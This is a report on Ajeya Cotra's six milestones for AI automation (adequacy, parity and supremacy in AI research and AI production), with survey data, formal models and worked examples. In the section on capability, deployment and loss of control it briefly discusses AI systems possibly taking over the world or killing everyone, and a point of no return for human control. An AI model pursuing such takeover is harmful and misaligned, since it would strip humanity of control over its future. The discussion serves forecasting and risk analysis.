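# Six milestones for AI automation: adequacy, parity and supremacy in AI research and AI production

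## Why does a forecast of "powerful AI" need a named milestone?

In April 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed six milestones for forecasting AI automation. Each marks how well AI systems could carry on without people, either in the research that improves AI or in the industry that physically produces it. Cotra meant them to replace a single target, usually "powerful AI" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Forecasters had argued for years about when AI would reach that target without agreeing on how to define it.

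Those arguments rely on timeline forecasts. A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches some milestone, but people mostly quote only its median, the date by which the odds are even. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the survey team fitted a curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. For machines that outperform people at every task, the average reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. Quoting only 2047 leaves out the one-in-ten chance that the forecast put on this happening within about four years of the survey.

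### What the terms have meant

Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* traces the term AGI to about 2007, when Ben Goertzel introduced it as a contrast to "narrow" AI, which can play chess and do little else. Later definitions added a standard of performance to this idea of breadth. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while Wikipedia describes AI that would "match or surpass human capabilities across virtually all cognitive tasks". Only Wikipedia's definition excludes manual work, and OpenAI's "most" is a much lower bar than Wikipedia's "virtually all". Researchers were still proposing new definitions in late 2025, including the thirty-three who signed *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues.

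The term "transformative AI" began as a way to avoid comparing AI with human minds. Holden Karnofsky defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, preferred this term to AGI because AI could change society enormously without ever matching human cognition. They also found all four existing definitions of it ambiguous. One referred to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" but didn't specify how radical. Even the comparison with the industrial revolution is hard to use in a forecast, because that revolution took about a century in Britain by their dating, and a transition of that kind has no obvious year of arrival.

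The vagueness of these definitions did little harm until the end of 2025, because every AI system plainly fell short of them. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin recalls that in October the programmer Andrej Karpathy was still dismissing AI agents, models that carry out long computer tasks on their own, as slop. Two months later Karpathy was calling them alien tools. Wiblin credits the change to Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, which programmers found they could leave to work on a sizeable project unsupervised.

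The policy writer Dean Ball then claimed that Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Cotra was among those who objected. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), she pointed out that Opus 4.5 could not manage a profitable vending machine, and that AI agents still lagged people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory. But she did not want to fight hard over the word "AGI". She says it "practically begs to be watered down", and she tries to avoid it.

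More facts about Opus 4.5 would probably not have ended this dispute. The model was better than most people at some valuable work and hopeless at other valuable work, and the phrase "most economically valuable work" comes with no method for adding the two up. The argument therefore came back with each new model. In February 2026, *AGI is here* claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 had settled the matter, using criteria that its author would have given in 2018: the ability to think, to plan and to achieve goals. Todd rejected similar claims because current systems were superhuman at some cognitive tasks and worse than almost all humans at others. In September, people had the same argument about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In the Information Age article *OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree*, Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, said he was confident that an eight-year-old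 could do some trivial things that Astra could not. In the same article, the AI governance researcher Rebecca Johnson pointed out that deciding which work is economically valuable already requires a value judgement.

Each camp can accuse the other of changing the standard. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* describes a habit of deciding, once a machine passes a test, that the test never required intelligence. Cotra's complaint about watering down is that the standard moves in the opposite direction. People also disagree when they are given the same definition. In October 2026 the outlet Cybernews polled a small sample of 103 researchers about a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, 22.3% answered that such a system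 already exists and 3.9% that nobody can build one.

### How far the wording moves the date

The clearest case comes from Metaculus, a website that pools the forecasts of its users. On July 26, 2026, its list of questions on AGI showed August 23, 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900. Counted from that day, the wait is about two years under one description and a little over six under the other. Both numbers come from the same site on the same day and from crowds of similar size, so most of the difference presumably lies in what each question demands. (They are no longer fresh. In November 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz wrote on his blog, thezvi, that many people were reevaluating their timelines after a new METR report, and the updates he covers moved the dates closer.)

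Surveys of AI researchers show a far larger gap, and a stranger one. The research group behind AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* has run its survey since 2016, and has put the question of general human-level performance in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Full automation of labour" arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. For both milestones the survey tells respondents to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to ignore work such as jury service where being human is the point. These are the years in which the pooled forecasts reach 50%:

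| Survey round | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The first three rows come from Grace and colleagues. The last comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on a survey round that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

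Grace and colleagues call the gap between the two dates surprising and say that they do not know what accounts for it. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can seemingly do every occupation too, or very nearly. Insofar as both questions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that the way of asking changed the answer. Grace and colleagues also list differences between the questions that may have mattered. Only the question about machine intelligence told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. People who received the question on labour had first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and had then thought of a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking of such a job may plausibly have led them to give later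 dates.

A less dismissive reading is that respondents see more in a job than its tasks. Wiblin draws this distinction for present systems, which do very well on short, well-specified assignments but poorly at running a business, where someone has to decide what needs doing. The researchers may have had this distinction in mind. Taken literally, the definition should leave no room for it, since "every task" presumably includes deciding what to do, but people do not always interpret definitions literally.

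In the 2023 survey, forecasts also varied with the way the question was asked, even when the definition stayed the same. The researchers asked half the respondents for the years by which they would give the milestone a 10%, 50% or 90% chance. They asked the other half how likely it was within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Respondents who named years gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance within 17 years, while those who named probabilities gave it the same chance within 34 years. Results in the 2016 and 2022 surveys differed in the same direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such effects among the well-documented biases of expert surveys.

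Writing down a definition is necessary but not enough. Cotra blames "bloodless phrases" such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all", which readers interpret very differently. Her remedy is to describe in detail the consequences that made the milestone worth forecasting.

A deliberately demanding definition can also make the forecast date later. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of a standing group of computer scientists, economists and technologists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the institute's median dates for AGI, which were 2050 among the experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting. The institute's definition requires AGI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single occupation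 that is hard for AI to master can delay the date.

The 2050 figure is also a conditional median, which assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel's median probability that most of its members will agree this has happened was 80%. If these medians are treated as one person's forecast, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (half of 80%), and the unconditional chance reaches 50% somewhat later. The eighteen-year gap between 2050 and Metaculus's 2032 therefore reflects at least three differences: a stricter definition, a condition and a different group of people.

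### Why nearness makes it worse

In an April 2026 post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that precise definitions matter more for shorter forecasts. Suppose the world would meet a loose definition of powerful AI three years before a strict one. Someone who expects the loose version in forty years would expect the strict one in forty-three, an increase of under 8%, which is small compared with the uncertainty in such a distant forecast. Someone who expects the loose version in four years would expect the strict one in seven, which is 75% longer. Cotra says that for forecasts of a few years, a change of definition "can easily double or triple" the median. The forecasts on the two Metaculus questions differ by a factor of about three.

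She applies this to her own January 2026 forecast of the "full automation" of AI research, which she defined as the point when firing the leading company's whole technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%. She says that number is pretty arbitrary. Nothing about AI research makes 25% the natural choice, and a smaller number would make the milestone harder to reach and its date later.

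The argument assumes that the gap between the two definitions stays about the same while the wait for both shrinks. That holds when the wait shrinks because years have passed, but it may not hold when the wait shrinks because progress has sped up. Faster progress should also carry AI from the loose definition to the strict one sooner, so the ratio between the two waits might barely change. The AI Impacts figures also fit the argument poorly, because the wording made a large difference even at long range. In 2023 the wait was 24 years for one milestone and 93 for the other.

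Plans surely depend more on which milestone a forecast means when the forecast dates are near. A government deciding what to have in place by 2030 has to distinguish between 2028 and 2032, but it can treat 2047 and 2116 alike.

### Capability, deployment, effect and loss of control

Two people can agree on a definition of "powerful AI" and still forecast different kinds of event. Mowshowitz lists six possible endpoints for "timelines", from the first system with a given ability to the death of every human. Four kinds of target are worth distinguishing.

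A forecast may be about a capability, meaning what some AI system could do if people let it. The AI Impacts questions are about capabilities, as are the AI Futures Project's successive milestones, such as an AI able to take over all AI research. A capability can exist in one company's laboratory with no visible sign outside.

Deployment is the work people have actually handed over to AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) tracks it for AI research and reports that, as of November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. That figure shows heavy use, but not whether the agents could keep the research going if the humans left.

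Karnofsky defined transformative AI by its effect on the world, and such effects can lag far behind capability. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark compares models with experienced professionals on realistic job tasks from 44 occupations. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* notes that GPT-5.2 matched the human experts while AI's economic impact remained muted. Epoch attributes this to a fault in the benchmark, but slow deployment could equally explain it. A forecaster who had predicted only that "AI matches human professionals" would be unable to tell whether the forecast had come true.

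The last kind of target is what Mowshowitz calls the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer make a practical difference to how things turn out. It is the hardest of the four to observe and perhaps the one over which people most easily misunderstand each other. In November 2026 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wrote that he was very worried humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Readers wondered what he meant, and an OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that some people use such language as a euphemism for human extinction and others for something milder, like gradual disempowerment.

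These events need not happen in a fixed order. Cotra thinks that AI systems could plausibly take over the world while still depending on people for key physical work, in which case humans would lose control before AIs could survive without them. But if AIs killed everyone while they still needed human labour, they would destroy themselves too. With the danger of extinction in mind, she proposed a milestone in January 2026 called a self-sufficient AI population, which could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. This milestone depends on deployment as well as capability, so it might remain unmet if AI could run power plants but people still ran them. Cotra considers this an advantage, because people who disagree about how quickly deployment will follow capability have a real disagreement about the future. She expects AI companies and chip factories to automate as fast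 as they can, with a delay of no more than a couple of years once the abilities exist.

The milestone of self-sufficient AI did expose a disagreement. Cotra wrote in January that such AI might arrive within five years and was more likely than not within ten, and she guessed that many people who say AGI is already here would find that view crazy. When she debated the journalist Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, for the magazine Asterisk, she argued that self-sufficient AI was nearly imminent, and he argued that it might never happen. They could debate humanoid robots and tacit knowledge, which is more useful than debating the meaning of "general". But self-sufficiency is a single milestone that looks very distant, and a great deal could happen before AI reaches it. The six milestones Cotra published in April mark stages of that progress by how much output would continue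 if the people were gone.

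## What are the six milestones?

Cotra came to the six milestones because she disliked the 25% figure in her earlier definition of full automation, part of a set of predictions she posted on Planned Obsolescence on January 14, 2026. The figure capped how much the leading company could slow down after firing its technical staff. In the same predictions, she described how she thought full automation would feel. Human researchers would give broad goals, each worth several person-years of work, to teams of thousands of AI agents, and the agents would run dozens of experiments on their own to reach them.

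The number is not quite consistent with the description, in which people still choose the goals, so firing them would take something away. A month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra described the same milestone as AIs doing "all the research ideation and implementation, no humans necessary". But a company that would lose 24% of its progress by firing its researchers would presumably want to keep them.

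In early April she replaced the single threshold with three, which she called adequacy, parity and supremacy. Each compares a sector's output in two situations, so nobody has to pick a percentage.

### The removal test

In her April post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra starts from the claim that removing the humans from any major sector of the economy has always meant losing 100% of its output. For example, farmers have far more machines than they had in the year 1000, but if people could no longer do any farm work, the combine harvesters would sit idle and everyone would starve, as their ancestors would have. Her method, which this report calls the removal test, is to ask how far output would fall if the people were removed, and how far it would fall if the machines were removed instead.

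The notation below is this report's, because Cotra uses no formulas. Let Y(H,A) be a sector's output with both its humans and AIs working, Y(0,A) its output with only the AIs, and Y(H,0) its output with only the humans.

- Adequacy is the first point at which Y(0,A) is above zero. The AIs can produce something without people, however little.
- Parity is the first point at which Y(0,A) is above Y(H,0). Losing the AIs would hurt the sector more than losing the humans.
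- Supremacy is the first point at which Y(0,A) is above Y(H,A). The sector would produce more if the humans left.

Farming today has not reached even adequacy, although machines account for most of the yield. Cotra guesses that farmers would lose well over 90% of it if they gave up their machines and worked like medieval peasants. If current output is 100, then Y(H,0) is below 10 by that guess, and Y(0,A), the output of machines without people, is zero. The two losses can total more than 190% because people and machines are complements, meaning each is worth more when the other is present. For the same reason, a claim that AI does 90% of the work in a sector does not show whether the sector has reached adequacy.

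To illustrate parity, suppose a research lab makes 100 units of progress a year with its people and AIs together, 40 with the AIs alone and 30 with the people alone. Its progress would fall by 60% without the people and by 70% without the AIs, so the lab has reached parity. It would still have good reason to keep its people. Cotra expects people to be better than AIs at many important subtasks when a sector first reaches parity, so making the AIs do those subtasks would slow the work considerably.

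She places her January milestone somewhat beyond parity. In the invented lab, it would require the AIs alone to make more than 75 units. That guarantees parity as long as the people alone would make 75 or fewer, which means the AIs speed up the joint work by at least a third. If the AIs help less than that, the lab can pass the January milestone without reaching parity, as it would if the AIs alone would make 80 units and the people alone 90. Such a lab could do nearly as well without one group or the other. That is hard to reconcile with AIs good enough to run it, but the definitions allow it.

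Cotra's example of supremacy is chess. She says that computers alone would easily beat human-computer teams if the aim were to win as many games as possible per dollar. A team can still draw against a computer, but only if the human defers to the team's computer on every move.

The words "per dollar" matter because, if including the human were free, a team could always match the computer by letting it play. Y(0,A) could then equal Y(H,A) but never exceed it. Supremacy therefore depends on people costing money or getting in the way. Cotra mentions the overhead of dealing with humans and the food they need to stay alive.

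### Two domains

Cotra applies the three thresholds to two domains, AI research and AI production, which gives six milestones. The thresholds could also apply to fields such as pharmaceuticals or finance, but she chose these two because she expects them to set the pace for everything else. AI research is the scientific and engineering work of making AI systems more capable. AI production is the physical side: chips, the factories that make them (fabs), the firms that equip those factories, power plants and whatever else goes into building and running AI.

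| | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | If all human researchers stopped work, AI agents would still advance the field, perhaps very slowly and through heaps of bad code. | If all the workers stayed at home, AIs and robots would still mine some ore, keep some power on and turn out a few chips. |
| Parity | The field would lose more progress by switching off its AIs than by sending home all its researchers. | The supply of chips and power would fall further without the AIs and their robots than without the workers. |
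| Supremacy | Research would go faster with no human researchers, because working with them would cost more than they added. | Mines, fabs and power plants would produce more with nobody in them. |

Cotra predicts larger consequences from some of these milestones. She thinks that at research parity, the world would effectively have millions of researchers working on AI, where it now has thousands. She also thinks production supremacy would extend to almost any physical goal that an alien could referee, such as mining ore, blowing something up or terraforming a planet. In her view, people would be worse than useless at all of these, and every country would rely on a wholly automated military. Someone could accept her definitions of the milestones and still reject these predictions.

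The cells also describe what would happen if people left, which may be very different from what people are doing at the time. A lab at research parity might still employ everyone it employs now. Apollo Research's *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* divides the human part of AI research into carrying out the work, reviewing it and making decisions, and treats the transfer as complete only when AI agents have both the ability and the authority to do all three. A thought experiment that removes the humans assumes the AIs have that authority. A company could therefore pass adequacy, or even parity, while its managers still approved every large training run.

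### How long after the people leave?

Cotra's post is short and informal, and she does not specify all the conditions of the experiment, such as when to measure the output. She thinks that if agents had to take over AI research today, they would get catastrophically stuck and progress would stop "within weeks". But she also allows that tens of thousands of them, churning out awful code, might "eventually, over years" advance the field a bit.

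Both could be true of the same agents, and whether they had reached adequacy would then depend on the measurement window. Measuring over the first month could put the milestone too early, since a training run already under way might finish without anyone's help, or too late, since a slow recovery after the first collapse would be missed. Short windows are also poorly suited to research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model.

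The length of time after the AI systems are removed also affects the human side of parity. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), some research staff at leading AI companies now delegate all their coding to AI systems. If those systems disappeared, the staff would struggle in the first week, but after a few months of coding themselves they would probably recover much of their old pace. Y(H,0) is therefore lowest just after the removal, so parity arrives earlier when output is measured over a short window.

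### Who gets the salaries and the chips?

A company that fires a researcher saves a salary and frees some computing power. Cotra does not say whether the AIs may use these savings, but she imagines "giant teams of AI agents" in the researchers' place, which suggests that they may. In a footnote to her January predictions, she let an AI spend about what a human would charge for the same task. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), likewise sets the budget for AI use and experiments at roughly the cost of a human doing the work. In the comments, he gives a range of 1% to 100% of the human cost, depending on the task.

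Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median OpenAI researcher with coding agents was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. At the 90th percentile, the figure was over $7,000. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000 for the median researcher and more than $1.75 million at the 90th percentile. Suppose the median researcher costs the company $600,000 a year. If the company fired that researcher and added the $600,000 to the $150,000 it already spends on their AI use, it could buy about five times as much AI labour at the same prices.

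Whether five times as much labour would help depends on whether AIs lack efficiency or capability. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), efficiency is how much an AI gets done per unit of computing power on a task it can do, while capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. More money makes up for low efficiency, but if research requires a task that AIs cannot do, no budget is enough to reach adequacy. Once AIs can do every indispensable task, even inefficiently, the budget may largely determine when they reach parity.

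Computing power is harder to divide than salaries, because researchers also need it for their experiments. A useful convention is to hold total computing power fixed, as Greenblatt and Lifland do in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* when they imagine AI companies with fewer researchers and less time. The AIs would then get the computing power that the departed researchers had used for experiments. If the AIs are removed instead, the humans should likewise get the chips that had been running them, and could use these for more experiments. That raises Y(H,0) and makes parity later than it would be if the chips fell idle.

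How pay is treated may matter most for supremacy. If the AIs can spend the money saved on salaries, a researcher has to add more than their salary would buy in AI labour, and even a very useful person could fail that test. If that money can't be spent, supremacy arrives only when people slow the work down. Cotra's remark about food suggests a demanding version in between, in which a person isn't worth even the cost of keeping them alive. AIs could reach supremacy over researchers on Silicon Valley salaries well before they reach it over people willing to work for their meals.

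### Which machines count as AI?

Cotra defines adequacy in terms of "machines" and parity in terms of "AIs". In the farming example, tractors stand in for the AIs. The difference in wording hardly affects adequacy, since AIs left to themselves would need computers and tools anyway.

Parity depends greatly on what counts as removing the AIs. If it meant removing every computer, nobody could train a model, and Y(H,0) would be zero. Any output from the AIs would then exceed it, so AI research would reach parity as soon as it reached adequacy. For the two milestones to differ, the humans have to keep their ordinary computers and software. Someone still has to decide whether "ordinary" includes a code editor that completes the programmer's line, or the programs that lay out circuits on a chip.

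The line is even harder to draw in factories. In their debate, Cotra and Lee both said that physical automation had been under way for a long time. Cotra dated some of it to the 1700s, and Lee expected that machines already did most of the routine tasks inside fabs. If a robot arm that repeats a single motion counts as AI, people without AI could make almost no chips, and production parity would come soon after production adequacy. If only general-purpose robots count, people would keep all the older equipment and parity would come later. Removing only the AI systems built after an agreed year would solve this problem, but the year would be the kind of arbitrary number that Cotra was trying to get rid of.

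### Progress at what?

In January Cotra measured research by benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems for AI. In April she used looser measures: productivity and advancing the frontier. The choice of measure matters because AIs do far better at work that produces a score.

Greenblatt has estimated how much better, using the length of task, in human working time, at which AIs succeed half the time. For software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, he puts this length at around 20 times what it is on METR's tasks. He thinks this is because an AI can write a set of tests and keep improving its work against them, catching its mistakes along the way. Most AI research doesn't allow this, because the experiments are expensive or the results take judgement to interpret. He also gave AIs the research task of improving something that experts had already optimised well. He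 tentatively estimates that they made as much progress as a strong professional would in between a few days and a little over a week, and they seemed to spend most of their time on small adjustments.

Those adjustments count as progress on a benchmark, so Y(0,A) is above zero by that measure, but it might still be zero on a measure that counted only new ideas. The choice of measure affects adequacy most, because the smallest gain on any accepted measure is enough to reach it. It affects parity less, because parity compares people and AIs on the same measure, though one based on benchmark scores would favour the AIs.

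Benchmarks may overstate AIs' abilities in this comparison. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that current benchmarks mostly test software engineering, with little emphasis on coming up with research ideas or deciding which to pursue. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends imply. If these sources are right, a forecaster thinking of benchmarks will date all the research milestones earlier than one thinking of the whole job.

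Production can also be hard to measure, even though chips and kilowatt-hours can be counted. AIs working alone might make older, cruder chips, which could match the human output in number but fall far short of it in computing power.

### Who may step in?

In the January test, a single company would lose its technical staff but keep its executives. Its rivals would keep all their researchers, and the AIs could copy their published results. In April, Cotra imagined all humans "magically prevented" from doing AI research anywhere. AIs that were good at following other people's discoveries could pass the January test but make no progress in the April one.

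During the debate, Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears and the rest of humanity tries to restart the fabs with the machines and textbooks left behind. He thought this could well take decades, because so much of the knowledge is in the heads of people who know which settings keep a particular machine working. This scenario can't measure Y(0,A), since the newly trained humans might be responsible for any recovery. But AIs would lack the same knowledge, so it matters whether they are allowed time to learn. Cotra replied that capable AIs could go through the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. If that counts, production adequacy comes earlier than if AIs had to know the job on the first day.

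Preparation raises a similar problem, because the same agents might fail the test if the staff left suddenly and pass it if the staff had time to prepare. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cites Anthropic's figure that sessions with its model Claude spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. If everyone left overnight, many of those sessions would wait forever, however capable the model was. With a month's notice, the staff could set the agents up to carry on and leave them instructions. Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing guidance for his largest software projects, and the AIs then did what looked to him like many months of useful work, with some reminders from him.

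Allowing people to retrain raises the estimate of what humans could produce without AIs. Cotra's figure for farming seems to assume that today's few farmers would have to manage without their machines. The loss would be smaller if millions of other people took up farming. The same could happen in AI research. Suppose a company's AIs become good enough for it to cut its research staff from 2,000 to 50. If Y(H,0) means the output of those 50 people, it is tiny, and the AIs easily exceed it. If the company may rehire the other 1,950 and give them time to catch up, Y(H,0) is much larger and parity comes later. Without a rule about rehiring, a company could reach parity by laying people off, even if its AIs didn't improve.

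## Must adequacy, parity and supremacy come in that order, and how far apart?

Under fairly mild assumptions, the three thresholds do have to come in that order. Suppose a sector has reached supremacy, so its AIs alone would produce more than its people and AIs together. If the AIs don't make the team slower than people working alone, the AIs alone must also outproduce the people alone, which is parity. People alone can't produce less than nothing, so the AIs alone must produce something, which is adequacy. In symbols:

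Y(0,A) > Y(H,A) ≥ Y(H,0) ≥ 0

The proof compares outputs over the same time window, with the same budget and measure of progress. If these differ between milestones, the order can fail. For example, AIs might keep up output for a week by continuing work already under way, then stall. If parity depended on the first week's output and adequacy on whether work was still going after a year, these AIs might pass the test for parity but fail the one for adequacy.

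The assumption that AIs don't slow the team down could also fail. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop about automating AI research, mentions a study in which AI slowed software developers down in some cases. In an extreme case, a team of people and AIs might produce 100 units when the people alone would produce 120 and the AIs alone 110. The team would have reached supremacy, because output would rise without the people, but not parity, because output would rise even more without the AIs. A company that noticed this would stop using the AIs, but it might not notice for some time.

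A sector can also fall back below a milestone it has reached. Toner and colleagues describe an "expanding pie", in which researchers keep finding that further progress needs some new kind of contribution that AIs cannot yet make. Each such discovery could return Y(0,A) to zero even after the sector had reached adequacy. The sector would still first reach the milestones in order, because the inequalities hold at every date. But the inequalities allow two milestones to arrive on the same day, and they don't determine how long the gaps will be.

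### A formula in which adequacy cannot arrive

Estimating the gaps requires some account of how people and AIs combine. Economists often use a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), a formula in which one input replaces another equally readily whatever the mix. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the inputs are research labour and computing power. With AI work (A) and human work (H) as the inputs instead, the formula is:

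Y = [αA^ρ + (1 − α)H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight α reflects how much AI work matters, and ρ reflects how easily one kind of work replaces the other. When ρ is below zero, the two are complements. With α = 1/2 and ρ = −1, for example, the formula becomes 2/(1/A + 1/H). As H shrinks towards zero, 1/H grows without limit and output falls to zero, however good the AIs are. When ρ is between zero and one, people and AIs are good substitutes. With α still 1/2, ρ = 1/2 and no people, output is A/4, which is above zero even for a weak AI.

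So in any given sector the AIs are either never adequate or always adequate, however much they improve, because only a change in ρ could alter that and the formula holds ρ constant. If people and AIs are complements, the formula also implies that people alone would produce nothing, which is plainly false of AI research. Supremacy is also impossible while A stays fixed, because adding people never lowers output in this formula.

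Economists didn't design the formula for cases where an input is removed entirely. Forethought points out that estimates of ρ often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, which is a far smaller change.

AIs can reach adequacy if the formula combines tasks instead of kinds of worker. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a set of tasks that must all be done. People can do all of them and machines only some. Each task goes to whichever does it more cheaply. The tasks are complements, but within a task that both can do, people and machines are substitutes. Without people, output therefore stays at zero until AIs can do every essential task, even if slowly.

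Uplift, the factor by which AIs speed up the team, can become very large before that happens. In one of Benjamin Jones's examples, AI takes over 90% of the tasks that human researchers do now and becomes infinitely productive at them, which makes research 225 times faster. If the people then left, research would stop, because nobody would be doing the other 10% of the tasks.

In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, adequacy never arrives. Each 1% rise in the level of technology shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by a fixed percentage. The share gets very small but never reaches zero, so AIs could not manage alone at any finite level of technology. This is presumably a mathematical convenience, not a prediction that people will always be essential.

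### A worked example

A hypothetical research team illustrates how the milestones could arrive one by one. For each unit of progress, someone must choose a direction, write the code and run the experiments, one task at a time. These tasks roughly follow Toner and colleagues' ranking of research work by how hard it appears to be for AI, which runs from engineering through experiments and ideas to strategy.

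Working alone, the people need 6 days for coding, 2 for experiments and 2 for choosing a direction, or 10 days in all. The AIs need half a day each for coding and experiments. When they work together, the AIs do those two tasks, the people choose the direction, and a unit takes 3 days. Suppose the AIs improve only at choosing directions:

| Days the AIs need to choose a direction | Days per unit for the AIs alone | Output lost if the people leave | What the AIs have reached |
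|---|---|---|---|
| They cannot do it | They never finish | 100% | No milestone |
| 40 | 41 | 93% | Adequacy |
| 8 | 9 | 67% | Parity |
| 3 | 4 | 25% | The edge of Cotra's January milestone |
| 2 | 3 | 0% | The edge of supremacy |

Removing the AIs would cut output by 70% in every row, because a unit would take 10 days instead of 3. The AIs reach parity once they need less than 9 days to choose a direction, which brings their total time per unit below 10 days. Once they need less than 2 days, the people no longer add anything, so any time or money spent on them is wasted.

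The team takes 3 days per unit in every row of the table, so nobody could tell from its output when adequacy or parity was reached. Cotra also says, in her April post on Planned Obsolescence, that it will be hard to tell when AIs reach adequacy, because no one would bother to hand research over to AIs that could barely do it.

The constant pace also complicates Cotra's expectation that research parity would massively accelerate AI progress. In the example, the acceleration came from the AIs' coding, before they could choose a direction, and reaching parity added nothing to it. Cotra expects the AIs at parity to amount to millions of researchers, and the speedup would come from their number and their ability to work usefully side by side.

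### How much of the team's pace must the AIs keep?

Uplift gives a simple test for parity. Call it s, and define it as Y(H,A) divided by Y(H,0). In the example it is 10/3, or about 3.3. Parity requires Y(0,A) to be above Y(H,0), and dividing both sides by Y(H,A) gives:

Y(0,A) / Y(H,A) > 1/s

The AIs alone must therefore keep more than 1/s of the team's pace, or 30% in the example. With the 20% productivity boost that Toner and colleagues use to illustrate an early stage of automation, the AIs would have to keep more than 83%. With a tenfold boost, they would need just over 10%.

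The standard for parity stays the same as uplift grows. The AIs have to match what the people could do alone, which in the example always means finishing in under 10 days. But they can meet that standard at a smaller fraction of the team's pace, because the team has become so much faster than its people alone. At an uplift of ten, a lab could have reached parity even though losing its researchers would cut its output by 89%. So evidence that a company would produce far less without its researchers is weak evidence that parity is far away.

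Supremacy requires the AIs alone to exceed the whole team's pace, which is s times the pace parity requires. The more AIs help people, the further apart these two milestones are.

The gaps between the milestones come from AIs being much better at some tasks than at others. If AIs were 10% slower than people at every task, they would add nothing to a team that does its tasks in sequence. If they then became 10% faster than people at every task, the people would add nothing, and the team would reach parity and come close to supremacy at the same time. Benjamin Jones's model has a similar case, in which machines are only just worth using. If they took over every remaining task at the same low productivity, AIs could be fully able to run a laboratory, but research would go no faster.

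### Is full automation "somewhat" beyond parity?

Cotra places her January milestone, a loss of less than 25%, somewhat beyond parity. The 1/s rule guarantees that parity comes first only when uplift is at least 4/3. An example with two tasks shows the kind of AI that can reach the milestone before parity.

Suppose people need 5 days for each of two tasks, while the AIs need 5.5 days for one and 6.5 for the other. A team working in sequence would give both tasks to the people, who are faster at each, and finish in 10 days. The AIs alone would need 12 days, so firing the people would reduce the team's pace by about 17%, well within Cotra's limit. Switching off the AIs would not slow the team at all. Because these AIs are slightly worse than people at both tasks, they pass the January test but are far from indispensable.

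Greenblatt's estimates for Redwood Research suggest that present AIs are much better at some tasks than at others. If AIs this uneven could run research alone at three-quarters of the team's pace, they would probably also be speeding the team up by well over a third. Cotra's ordering seems right for the AIs she has in mind.

Her word "somewhat" is harder to defend. To pass the January test, the AIs alone have to work at more than 0.75 × s times the pace of the people alone. That is 2.5 times in the three-task example, where the time the AIs need to choose a direction has to fall from 9 days to 3, and 7.5 times at an uplift of ten. The January milestone's distance from supremacy is the same at any uplift, because AIs at 75% of the team's pace need to become a third faster to match it. When uplift is large, "somewhat short of supremacy" describes the milestone better than "somewhat beyond parity".

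### One stubborn task

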